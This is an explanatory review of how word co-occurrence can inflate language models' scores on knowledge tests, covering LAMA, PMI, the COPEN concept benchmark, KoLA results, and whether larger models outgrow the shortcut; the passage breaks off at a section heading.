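# Word Co-occurrence Shortcuts in Tests of Language Models' Knowledge, and Whether Larger Models Outgrow Them

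## Knowledge tests and word co-occurrence

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words by training on a very large body of text. Researchers test what these models know about the world with questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" A model can guess many of the right answers just because some names appear together so often in writing, so a high score may not show that the model has stored the facts, though most readers take it to. Two words or names co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of text, such as a sentence or a document. A model that answers from co-occurrence uses a shortcut, a cue that often gives the right answer on a test without the knowledge the test should measure.

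Shortcuts are hard to detect from a test score, because a model earns the same point whether it knows the fact or relies on a frequent word pairing. Researchers disagree about whether larger models outgrow these shortcuts, and much of the disagreement comes from how tests score answers and what exactly researchers count.

### How a model answers, and how a test scores it

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes two ways of training language models. Both begin by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the fill-in-the-blank method, used for Google's 2018 model BERT, the training program hides some tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary for each gap. The GPT models and most later chatbots instead predict the next token from everything before it. Both methods repeatedly adjust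 the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the true token gets a little more probability. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's scale.

This procedure does not distinguish facts from habits of phrasing. "Ottawa" after "The capital of Canada is" and "butter" after "bread and" are both likely continuations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that this kind of training would produce a model that makes errors even if the training text had none.

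Tests turn the probabilities into scores in several ways. In a cloze probe the model fills a gap in a sentence, and the tester checks how high the right word ranks. In a multiple-choice test the tester can add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option and take the option with the highest total:

score(option) = Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the option)

The raw sum favours short options, since every extra token lowers it. It also favours options that are probable whatever the question. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare dividing by the number of characters, which corrects for length, with subtracting log P(option), the option's log-probability without the question, which corrects for familiarity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports evidence of the bias towards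 familiar options, finding that popular wrong options reliably lower accuracy.

A tester can also print the options with letters and compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models of two billion parameters each, identical except for their training text, under two setups that differed in format, correction, metric and averaging. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 would be a full reversal. They also found that the gap-filling format gives a clearer signal for small models, while lettered options become competitive for larger ones. When larger models score higher on lettered questions, part of the gain may therefore come from handling the format better rather than from knowing more.

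Free-answer tests remove the answer options and any clues they carry. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 short questions, such as where the scientist David Hibbett took his first degree. Models answer without a search tool, and another model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The final score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right has shares of 0.45 and 0.75, and scores 0.56.

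### The LAMA probe

Research on stored facts usually starts from a cloze probe called LAMA, for "language model analysis". Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested whether a model could stand in for a knowledge base, a database that holds facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They defined knowledge purely by behaviour, so a model knows a fact if it predicts the hidden object in a sentence that expresses the fact. For most relations they wrote a template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", inserted the subject, blanked out the object and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words. The main score is the percentage of facts for which the right word ranks first. They included only single-token objects, which simplifies scoring but excludes many names.

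BERT-large, the largest of the six models, had 340 million parameters. The table compares its scores with those of a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common object.

| Facts | Number | BERT-large (%) | Most common object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, one-to-one relations | 937 | 74.5 | 1.8 |
| Wikidata, many-to-one relations | 20,006 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| Wikidata, many-to-many relations | 13,096 | 24.3 | 22.0 |
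| Births and deaths, from Wikipedia | 5,527 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Common sense, from ConceptNet | 11,458 | 19.2 | 4.8 |

On one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, BERT-large scores far higher than a baseline that ignores the subject. On many-to-many relations it leads by only about two points, so a model could score nearly as well without using the subject.

Petroni and colleagues argued that scores like these are a lower bound on what a model knows, since a different wording might elicit a fact that the template missed. In one of their own examples, BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" ranked first and "dog" third, which LAMA counts as a failure. Newer work adds that a model can hold a fact and still not produce it. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts in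 its test but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on multi-token answers in English, although this cue also reveals part of the answer.

Wrong answers can hide knowledge, but right answers can mislead too. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT-large may have done well because it had learned which objects co-occur with which subjects, without understanding the sentences. If so, some of its points are undeserved, and a LAMA score can't safely be treated as either a lower or an upper bound on what a model knows.

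### Counting pairs

Checking for this takes counts from the training text. Let n(s) be the number of documents that mention a subject s, n(s, a) the number that mention both s and a possible answer a, and N the number of documents in all. The co-occurrence count is n(s, a). Dividing it by the subject's own count gives the conditional probability of the answer given the subject:

P(a | s) = n(s, a) / n(s)

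A word such as "London" appears in so many documents that it co-occurs with nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, allows for this by comparing how often a pair appears with how often it would appear by chance:

PMI(s, a) = log₂ [ P(s, a) / (P(s) × P(a)) ] = log₂ [ P(a | s) / P(a) ]

Here P(s, a) is n(s, a) / N, and P(s) and P(a) are the corresponding shares for each word alone. A value of 0 means the pair appears as often as expected by chance, and each additional point doubles its frequency relative to chance.

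Church and Hanks proposed a version of this measure for makers of dictionaries in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990). One of their examples is the phrase "set off" in a collection of 7.3 million words. "Set" appears about 250 times per million words and "off" about 556 times, so chance alone would put "off" directly after "set" about once in the whole collection. The phrase appeared nearly 70 times, which gives a PMI of about 6.1. They also noted two weaknesses that still apply. The measure is unstable for rare pairs, so they ignored any pair with a count of five or less. The result also depends on the size of the window of text, because narrow windows pick out fixed phrases while wide ones pick out shared topics.

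*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) uses an invented example to show how counts can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose "Canada" appears in a training text with "Toronto" 246 times, with "Ottawa" 19 times and with "London" 8 times. A program that completes "The capital of Canada is" with the word that most often appears with "Canada" would answer Toronto. Ranking by conditional probability gives the same answer, because it divides every count by the same n(Canada), so Toronto still scores about 13 times as high as Ottawa. PMI would rank Ottawa above Toronto only if the text as a whole mentions Toronto more than 13 times as often as Ottawa.

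None of these formulas includes a term for the relation, so they produce the same ranking for "The largest city in Canada is", where Toronto is the correct answer.

### Why counts are useful, and when they mislead

Co-occurrence is still useful evidence, and one method of extracting facts from text relies on it. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) started from a database of known facts and assumed that any sentence naming both members of a related pair might express the relation. "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" does so clearly. "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France" also names a place and the country that contains it, but its wording is a poor guide to that relation. Their program therefore learned from the words and grammar around each pair and combined evidence from many sentences. It extracted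 10,000 facts, of which about two thirds were correct. The pair alone identifies which sentences to examine, but the other words are needed to determine the relation, since a sentence containing "Steven Spielberg" and "Saving Private Ryan" could be about directing, writing or producing.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took 300 trivia questions and, for each one, checked by hand a random training document that mentioned both the question's main entity and the answer. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none.

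A correct answer is therefore ambiguous when it often co-occurs with the subject of the question. The model may have learned the pairing, or it may have learned the fact from documents that state it, and the co-occurrence count is high in both cases. The pairing is a spurious correlation when it does not arise from the fact being tested. Texts mention Toronto alongside Canada because of business, sport and population, so the pairing is spurious for a question about Canada's capital. Relying on such a pairing gives a wrong answer when the word that co-occurs most often with the subject is not the true answer.

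The examples so far have been facts about entities (particular people, places and works). These facts are mostly arbitrary, and nobody can work out Dante's birthplace, for example, from other things they know. Knowledge of a concept is knowledge of a kind of thing, including its properties (birds have feathers) and its place among broader and narrower kinds (a bulldog is a dog, and a dog is an animal). It also supports inference, so someone who knows that ravens are birds and that birds have feathers can conclude that ravens have feathers without having read the two words together. LAMA includes items of both sorts and scores them in the same way. Given "Birds have", BERT-large ranked "wings" first and "feathers" third, so LAMA counted a true statement as an error. If "feathers" had come first, that would have been little evidence that the model knew the concept, because it can produce a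 word that often appears with "birds" without making any inference.

### Rare facts and stronger rivals

Researchers often use the same name for two different patterns. One is frequency dependence, which means that a model is less accurate on a fact when the fact's subject and answer rarely appear together in the training text. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when roughly 10 documents contained the pair, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. To detect this pattern, a researcher only needs to count how often the subject appears with the right answer.

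Frequency dependence doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because a model that learned facts properly but needed to read each one several times would show it too. Co-occurrence bias is the more specific problem of a model preferring a wrong answer that appears with the subject more often than the right answer does. To detect this bias, a researcher must also look at the wrong answer the model gave and compare how often each answer appears with the subject.

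The Canada example can be used to separate frequency dependence from co-occurrence bias. If every count were multiplied by 100, Canada would appear with Ottawa 1,900 times and with Toronto 24,600 times. Ottawa would no longer be a rare answer, so if only frequency mattered, we would expect a better result. But Toronto's count would still be about 13 times Ottawa's, so a model with a strong co-occurrence bias would still answer Toronto. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) studies this kind of relative frequency. It reports that popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge, and that the effect strengthens as the gap in popularity grows and as models get larger.

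*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5's wrong answers with the right ones on questions about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. A model might name a film's producer instead of its director. A larger share, 40% to 70%, were better known than the right answer, which is a preference for famous names and needs no link to the subject. Among the films that GPT-3.5 got wrong, the right director shared a median of 5 documents with the film, while the name it gave shared only 2. The typical error was therefore not a name that co-occurred with the film more often, which limits how many errors co-occurrence bias can explain. These counts come from Wikipedia because OpenAI has not published the model's training text.

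In practice the two patterns are easy to confuse. When the right answer appears with the subject in only one or two documents, almost any other plausible answer may appear with it more often. An error that looks like bias may then occur simply because the model hasn't learned the fact.

### What "scale removes the shortcut" can mean

The claim that larger models outgrow the shortcut can mean at least three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

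On the simplest interpretation, larger models make fewer errors, but that doesn't show how they arrive at their answers. A larger model might have learned more facts, or it might have learned more precisely which words tend to occur together.

Someone may mean instead that the link between errors and word counts gets weaker, so that rare facts catch up with common ones or a rival's lead stops predicting mistakes. Kang and Choi had this link in view when they concluded that scale does not cure co-occurrence bias. It need not move in step with accuracy, as a formula from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, makes clear. They asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics, checked the references automatically, and fitted a curve to the results of 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

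quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for its frequency in the training text. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. P and S together explain 60% of the variance. If q is the quality, the effect of a small change in log₁₀ S is β × q × (1 − q), which is largest when q is one half and shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. By this formula, a model that grows from poor to middling makes fewer errors but depends more on frequency. Its dependence on frequency falls only with further growth, as its errors continue to fall. The formula describes frequency dependence across topics and does not cover co-occurrence bias.

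On the remaining reading, the cue accounts for a smaller share of the errors that larger models still make. Testing this requires sorting individual mistakes by cause, which is harder than counting them. The share can rise even as the number of mistakes due to the cue falls, if other mistakes disappear faster. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports a similar pattern, in which larger models store more of the facts and a growing fraction of their errors involves facts they store but fail to recall.

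## COPEN, a test of concepts designed to resist co-occurrence

A test can distinguish knowledge from familiar word pairings by using wrong options that are more closely associated with the subject than the right one is. *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this in part of its test of concepts. The paper concludes that language models lack conceptual knowledge, that word co-occurrence causes some of their errors, and that larger models do only marginally better. Its scores support the first conclusion for the models of the time, but the evidence for the other two is weaker.

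COPEN contains about 24,000 items based on a tree of 446 concepts in which, for example, horse sits under mammal and mammal under animal. Peng and colleagues assembled the tree from two public databases, DBpedia and Wikidata, and linked 45 million Wikidata entities to it. They then split the tree by its broadest concepts. Training items use 11 of these, such as organisation, language and award, with everything beneath them, while test items use 12 others, such as species, food and disease. A model therefore can't pass the test by memorising facts about the concepts it saw in training.

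### The three tasks

In the similarity task, a model gets the name of an entity and 21 candidates, and has to pick the candidate most similar in kind. For Inter Milan, the right choice is Pohang Steelers, since both are football clubs. Milan is also on the list, and it appears in text with Inter Milan far more often than Pohang Steelers does. Five of the 20 wrong candidates come from neighbouring concepts (birds, say, if the query is a mammal) and the other 15 from more distant ones, such as countries. Random guessing succeeds 4.8% of the time.

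The property task asks whether a general statement is true, for example "Mammals raise their young on milk". Peng and colleagues took true statements from GenericsKB, a collection of general statements found in ordinary text, and made false ones by swapping in the name of another concept. Annotators checked the labels. Random guessing would score 50%. A stricter version uses 102 chains of concepts, and a model earns credit only if it judges the property correctly for every concept in a chain. For the chain of horse, mammal and animal, a model has to answer true, true and false, because horses and mammals raise their young on milk but animals in general do not.

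In the sentence task, the model reads a sentence about an entity and picks the concept that the sentence supports. For "Dolly is running on the grassland" and the chain horse, mammal, animal, the right answer is animal, because the sentence doesn't show that Dolly is a mammal. Some entities belong to several chains. Jimmy Carter was a writer, a businessman and a politician, but a sentence about President Carter nominating someone to a court supports only politician. Guessing is right 27.7% of the time on average.

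The rule behind the sentence task is partly a convention. Someone who knows that Dolly is a horse could truthfully answer "horse", and COPEN would still mark the answer wrong. The human annotators were trained in the rule, but a model tested without training has to infer it from the wording of a template.

### How the filter lowers scores

To keep co-occurrence from giving away the answers, Peng and colleagues used GloVe, a 2014 method that represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. GloVe fits the vectors to counts of how often words appear near each other in a large body of text. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

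cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Earlier work had found that GloVe vectors contain a lot of information about which words occur together but little about which things are of the same kind, so they were a convenient stand-in for the co-occurrence shortcut.

For each query entity, the program samples five possible answers of the right kind and keeps the one whose vector is least similar to the query's. It then samples wrong candidates one at a time until it has kept 20. It always keeps a candidate that is more similar to the query than the answer is, and it keeps any other candidate with a probability of 20%.

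A rough calculation shows how strongly this works against GloVe. Suppose only one in twenty of the sampled entities is more similar to the query than the answer is. These entities would make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95), or about 21%, of the wrong candidates on the finished list, roughly four out of 20. A program that always chose the most similar vector would be right only if all 20 wrong candidates were less similar than the answer, which would happen about 1% of the time. If half of the sampled entities were more similar, the program would almost never be right.

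So the procedure itself lowers scores. A model that knew some concepts and relied on association for the rest would gain points on an ordinary list but lose them on this one. A score of 20% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model can match things by kind in ordinary text, where association often helps. Peng and colleagues report no scores for unfiltered lists, so the size of the effect is unknown. But a score well above 4.8% is better evidence of knowledge here than on most tests, because the most obvious shortcut leads to wrong answers.

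The filter is also imprecise. GloVe vectors carry a little information about what kind of thing a word names, so the procedure probably discards some answers because they are good matches. And a pairing that is weak in GloVe can be strong in BERT, which was trained on different text with a different method.

Shared words in names can also give away answers. A model could match Stanford University with University of California just because both contain "University". Peng and colleagues removed such items from COPEN but tested the models on 688 of them separately. BERT scored 68.9% on items with a shared word and 20.3% on items without one. BART, a model that reads damaged text and writes out the repaired version, scored 75.9% and 14.4%. Across six models, the difference ranged from 26 to 62 points. The two sets of items may differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that a test that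 didn't remove shared-word items would mostly measure word matching.

### Scores beside chance and human performance

Peng and colleagues ran the main comparison on BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT), GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BART and T5, a Google model that handles every task by reading one text and writing another. All six were small by later standards, with roughly 110 to 220 million parameters.

They tested each model in three ways. In zero-shot probing, the model gets no training on the task, and the tester puts each option into a template and compares the probabilities the model assigns. A linear probe trains a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the item, leaving the model unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters on the training items. The table gives the range across the six models, in per cent.

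| Task | Chance | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Fine-tuned | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity of the same kind | 4.8 | 7.9–20.3 | 4.3–16.1 | 18.3–27.9 | 79.5 |
| Property, single statements | 50.0 | 48.7–55.9 | 58.5–66.9 | 68.1–72.5 | 91.4 |
| Property, whole chain | 7.2 | 14.7–22.5 | 10.5–24.2 | 16.7–23.2 | 91.2 |
| Concept a sentence supports | 27.7 | 31.4–42.3 | 24.7–43.7 | 47.4–54.2 | 85.6 |

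The human scores come from people with no linguistics background who had seen a few examples. On the similarity task, they answered 1,000 of the filtered test items, so the filter alone can't explain why the best fine-tuned model trails them by more than 50 points.

The zero-shot figures depend a lot on how the tester scores the template. BERT gets 20.3% on the similarity task when the score is the probability of the query's name, 11.3% when it is the probability of the whole sentence, and 7.5% when it is the probability of the candidate's name. The query's name is the same for every candidate, so scoring it removes the advantage of familiar candidates. Peng and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best one for each model, so the zero-shot figures are slightly inflated.

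Peng and colleagues treat zero-shot scores as a lower bound on a model's knowledge and fine-tuned scores as an upper bound, but neither bound is strict. Linear probes sometimes score below zero-shot probing despite being trained, and they suggest that the probes learned shallow patterns in the training concepts that failed on the test concepts. Fine-tuning may have the same problem. When they reshuffled the data so that the same concepts appeared in training and testing, fine-tuned BERT rose from 27.3% to 63.4% on the similarity task. They attribute the rise to leakage, since the model could now learn about the concepts from the training items. The rise also means that the lower score partly measures how well a model transfers a newly learned task from organisations and languages to species and diseases.

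On the similarity task, all six models ranked wrong candidates from neighbouring concepts above those from distant ones, so even their wrong answers reflected some information about kinds. For BERT, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by a candidate's position, so a higher score means nearer the top) was 25.1% for neighbouring concepts and 15.7% for distant ones. The models could tell an animal from a country more reliably than a mammal from a bird. Peng and colleagues sorted these candidates by kind, not co-occurrence, so their figures don't show how often a model wrongly chose a candidate like Milan.

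### Why scores collapse along a chain

Fine-tuned models judge about 70% of single statements correctly but get every statement right in only about 20% of chains. Peng and colleagues take this to mean that models recall properties of individual concepts but hardly understand how properties pass down from broader concepts to narrower ones.

Scores fall partly because the test requires several right answers in a row. The chance rate of 7.2% matches random guessing on chains of about 3.8 statements, since 0.5 to the power 3.8 is 0.072. A model that judged each statement independently and was right 70% of the time would complete about 0.7 to the power 3.8, or 26%, of the chains. The same calculation predicts scores between 23% and 30% for the six fine-tuned models, given their accuracies on single statements. They scored between 17% and 23%, about the same as independent judgments of that accuracy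 would, or somewhat worse.

The calculation predicts that people, who were 91.4% accurate on single statements, would complete about 71% of the chains, but they completed 91.2%. Someone who understands that mammals are animals can use one judgment to check another. So the comparison with people supports Peng and colleagues' conclusion, although the raw fall from 70% to 20% exaggerates the failure.

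The zero-shot chain scores are harder to interpret. BERT, GPT-Neo and T5 each got 23 of the 102 chains right (22.5%), although BERT and GPT-Neo were close to chance on single statements. These models may have given the same answer for every concept in a chain, responding to the wording of the property rather than the concept. That would earn credit on every chain where the property holds throughout and none where it stops holding partway up. If so, scoring three times the chance rate on chains doesn't show that the models understand them.

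### False properties and matching text

When the fine-tuned models misjudged a statement, they more often accepted a false one than rejected a true one. False acceptances made up 78.0% of BERT's errors, 72.5% of RoBERTa's, 65.9% of BART's, 64.6% of GPT-2's, 58.3% of T5's and 52.5% of GPT-Neo's. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the figure for a model with no bias toward either answer would be 50%, so GPT-Neo shows hardly any bias. Peng and colleagues call these false acceptances conceptual hallucination, meaning that the model attributes to a concept a property the concept doesn't have.

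They suspected that the models were relying on word co-occurrence. Their example is a Wikipedia article about a temple, which mentions the World Monuments Fund and the preservation of painted decoration. A model that had read it might accept "Monuments are used for decoration" because it had seen the words together, although the article makes no such claim.

To test the idea they used BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents by how well they match a query. In its usual form, the score of a document d for a query q is a sum over the query's words t:

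BM25(q, d) = Σ idf(t) × f(t, d) × (k + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k × (1 − b + b × |d| / L) ]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times word t appears in document d, |d| is the document's length and L is the average document length. The weight idf(t) is larger for words that appear in few documents, so "monuments" counts for more than "used". The constant k limits how much repetition adds, and b controls the correction for long documents. Peng and colleagues treated each statement as a query, found the Wikipedia document with the highest score and used that score to measure how much the statement's words co-occur. They then grouped the false statements by score and calculated how often the models accepted them. BERT's acceptance rate rose with the score, and the other models showed a similar pattern. Peng and colleagues call the correlation strong but present it in plots, without a coefficient.

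The pattern fits their explanation, but the measure is rough. A high score shows that one document contains many of the statement's words, but it is weak evidence of how often those words appear together in the whole training text. Because the formula sums over words, longer statements tend to score higher, as do statements with rare words. Wikipedia is only part of most of these models' training text.

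A second difficulty is that when Peng and colleagues make a false statement by swapping a concept for a similar one, the new statement often matches some document well but is also nearly true. "Animals raise their young on milk" is closer to the truth than "Bridges raise their young on milk", and it presumably matches more text. If models accept the first more readily, they may be confusing two similar concepts rather than relying on how often words co-occur. Separating these explanations would require false statements that are equally plausible but differ in how often their words co-occur. The later tests COMPS and EWoK come closer to this by comparing sentences that differ in only a few words.

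Fine-tuning could also have taught the models the shortcut. True statements in the training items came from real sentences, and false ones were made by substitution. Statements with familiar word combinations were therefore more likely to be true, and a model could learn that rule and apply it to new concepts. Peng and colleagues attribute the pattern to pre-training, the original training on raw text, but they measured it only after fine-tuning. Repeating the analysis on models that haven't been fine-tuned would be difficult, because their zero-shot accuracy on these statements is close to 50%.

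### Answers that ignore the sentence

For the sentence task, Peng and colleagues looked at what a model answers when given only the entity, without the sentence. They call this the out-of-context prediction. For Dolly it might be "mammal", which the model could have learned from training text about her. If the model still answers "mammal" when given a sentence saying that Dolly is running on the grassland, it has kept its default answer even though the sentence requires a different one.

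Most zero-shot errors repeated the out-of-context prediction. The share was 76.7% for GPT-2, 75.9% for RoBERTa, 72.9% for BERT, 71.8% for BART, 60.4% for GPT-Neo and 59.2% for T5.

Some of these matches would happen by luck. Suppose an item has n options, the default is equally likely to be any of them whatever the right answer is, and the model's errors are random. A wrong answer can match the default only if the default is itself wrong, which has a probability of (n − 1)/n. The error then falls on it with a probability of 1/(n − 1). Multiplying the two gives

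P(match | error) = (n − 1)/n × 1/(n − 1) = 1/n

This equals the chance of guessing the right answer, which averages about 28% for COPEN. The observed shares are two to three times as high, so coincidence is unlikely to explain them.

It is less clear that the models were relying on memories of the entities. A model might prefer "animal" to "mammal" because "animal" is a more common word, in which case it would give the same answer without the sentence, or for a name it had never seen. Peng and colleagues could have checked this by replacing Dolly with an invented name, much as choices-only tests remove the question to see whether a model can answer from the options alone. It would also help to know how often the models kept their default when they were right. If a model repeats its default on 70% of all items, finding the same rate among its errors shows that it mostly ignores the sentence,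 but not that this habit causes the errors.

The errors also differ from co-occurrence bias because the default answer is often true. Dolly is a mammal, and Carter did write books. Among entities with more than one chain, the models chose the right chain but the wrong level in 68% to 88.5% of errors, as with Dolly. In the rest, they chose the wrong chain, such as confusing a politician with a writer. Peng and colleagues conclude that hierarchy is harder for models than telling meanings apart. But choosing the level also depends most on the task's convention, and the untrained models had no examples of it.

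### What changed with size

The size comparison covers several versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5. T5 has the widest range of sizes, from about 60 million parameters to 11 billion. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with zero-shot scores first and fine-tuned scores second.

| T5 parameters | Same kind | Property, single statements | Concept a sentence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 11.6 / 11.5 | 52.5 / 71.9 | 40.1 / 44.3 |
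| 220 million | 15.2 / 27.9 | 55.9 / 72.5 | 42.3 / 53.2 |
| 770 million | 20.9 / 32.3 | 52.4 / 73.7 | 42.6 / 55.5 |
| 3 billion | 19.2 / 41.2 | 49.4 / 76.4 | 47.0 / 57.5 |
| 11 billion | 24.8 / 43.7 | 46.7 / 78.6 | 41.3 / 57.3 |

Peng and colleagues call the improvements generally marginal. This fits the sentence task, where the fine-tuned score barely changes beyond 770 million parameters and the zero-shot score ends about where it began. It doesn't fit the similarity task, where the fine-tuned score rises from 27.9% at 220 million parameters to 43.7% at 11 billion. Over that fiftyfold increase in size, the fine-tuned models closed about 31% of the gap to human performance on the similarity task, 32% on single property statements and 13% on the sentence task.

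Zero-shot accuracy on properties falls from 55.9% to 46.7% as T5 grows beyond 220 million parameters. This may not be inverse scaling, because all of the scores are so close to 50% that the template may be failing to draw out what the models know. The linear probe is an even poorer guide to whether scale helps T5. On the similarity task, its accuracy stays at chance, between 4.7% and 5.0%, at every model size, while fine-tuning the same models raises accuracy to as much as 43.7%.

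Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter and 11-billion-parameter models differently from the smaller ones. They used BitFit, which saves computation by adjusting only the bias terms, the constants added inside each layer. They cite evidence that BitFit performs about as well as full fine-tuning. If it performs slightly worse, the comparison understates the benefit of size.

The other two families improved more slowly, over a narrower range. On the similarity task, fine-tuned BERT rose from 18.0% in its small version to 29.5% in its large one, and GPT-2 rose from 20.1% in its smallest version to 25.3% in its largest. GPT-2 stayed near 54% on the sentence task at every size.

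All of these figures measure accuracy. Peng and colleagues ran the BM25 and out-of-context analyses on only one size of each model, so their results can't show whether an 11-billion-parameter model's mistakes follow word statistics less closely than a small model's.

### KoLA's results on 28 models

A year later Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reran the three tasks in *KoLA*, a larger test of 28 models, including GPT-4. They identified the tasks by name as COPEN's and drew 100 items for each from pools the same size as COPEN's test sets. The models received up to five worked examples and had to write out an answer. The prompt for the sentence task also included an instruction to ignore what they knew about the entity, which makes the convention much clearer than in the original.

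KoLA's main results are standardized scores. For each task, Yu and colleagues subtract the average over all models from a model's score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a value z. They then stretch the values to run from 0 to 100:

s = 100 × (z − z_min) / (z_max − z_min)

An appendix gives the raw accuracies. The table shows raw accuracy in per cent, followed by the standardized score in brackets. A dash means the model failed to produce a reasonable answer on more than 90% of the items.

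| Model | Parameters | Same kind | Property | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not published | 45 (69.5) | 77 (48.6) | 59 (51.4) |
| FLAN-UL2 | 20 billion | 35 (59.0) | 73 (47.1) | 62 (53.0) |
| FLAN-T5 | 11 billion | 39 (63.2) | 75 (47.8) | 55 (49.1) |
| T0++ | 11 billion | 8 (30.5) | 53 (39.2) | 17 (27.8) |
| UL2 | 20 billion | – (22.0) | – (18.4) | – (18.3) |
| GPT-3, untuned | 175 billion | – (22.0) | 1 (18.7) | – (18.3) |

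The standardized scores are misleading when compared across tasks. By this measure, GPT-4 does best on the similarity task, with 69.5, and worst on properties, with 48.6. But its raw accuracy is 45% on similarity and 77% on properties. Most of the other models did so badly on similarity that 45% stands out, while many scored in the seventies on properties. A standardized score describes a model's position among the 28 tested, so it would have been different if Yu and colleagues had picked other models.

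GPT-3 scored near the floor mostly because of the answer format. It got 1% on true-or-false statements, where guessing would get about 50%, so ignorance alone can't explain the score. The model must have failed to write a usable "true" or "false" almost every time, and it had no instruction tuning to teach it to follow such requests. The standardized floor equals a raw accuracy of zero, so format failures count as wrong answers. All eight untuned models were at or next to that floor on all three tasks. GPT-2, with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, had scored 51.5% on properties when Peng and colleagues compared probabilities instead of asking it to write an answer.

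UL2 and FLAN-UL2 are a more direct example, since FLAN-UL2 is UL2 with instruction tuning. Both have 20 billion parameters, but UL2 has no usable score on any task, while FLAN-UL2 gets 35%, 73% and 62%. The type of tuning matters too. FLAN-T5 and T0++ are both instruction-tuned and have 11 billion parameters each, but FLAN-T5 scores 39% on the similarity task and T0++ scores 8%. With differences this large between models of equal size, KoLA can't isolate the effect of scale on conceptual knowledge.

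The small samples add further uncertainty. With 100 items, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five points. FLAN-UL2's three-point lead over GPT-4 on the sentence task could easily be due to chance, and even GPT-4's ten-point lead on the similarity task is weak evidence of a real difference.

Yu and colleagues also found that models that recalled facts well tended to do well on the concept tasks, and they infer that these tasks rely heavily on memory. Format may explain some of this correlation, because a model that can't produce a usable answer scores badly on both. But one of the items they print supports the inference. The model has to choose which of 21 entities is most similar to *Botryosphaeria stevensii*, and the answer is djon djon, because both are fungi. A model that understands what a fungus is could still get this wrong if it had never learned what djon djon is.

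GPT-4's raw scores of 45%, 77% and 59% are nearly the same as those of the fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter T5 (43.7%, 78.6% and 57.3%), though GPT-4 needed only a handful of examples where T5 had needed thousands. Both models scored well below humans (79.5%, 91.4% and 85.6%), so even a model that could follow the instructions had not closed the gap by 2023.

No results for COPEN on models released in 2025 or 2026 appear to have been published, so it is unknown whether the gap remains. Researchers have followed up Peng and colleagues' call for training methods aimed at concepts. *ConcEPT* (2024) adds a training task in which the model predicts which concept an entity belongs to, using an existing taxonomy. *Conceptizer* (2026) trains models on groups of words that mean the same thing in context, and compares this method with three alternatives, including ordinary next-token training and training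 on randomized synonyms. Its method had the best overall score on four sets of science questions in eight of the nine models tested. On common-sense questions, its method, ordinary training and the unmodified model each scored best in three models. The science gains are consistent with better knowledge of concepts, but these question sets lack COPEN's filter, so the models could also have improved by learning more useful associations between words.

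## Comparing answers with counts from the training text

Peng and colleagues estimated co-occurrence indirectly, from GloVe vectors and BM25 scores. When a developer publishes a model's training text, researchers can count word pairs directly and compare the counts with the model's right and wrong answers. This method is observational because nobody changes the training text, so it is hard to tell cause from correlation.

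### What counts as a co-occurrence

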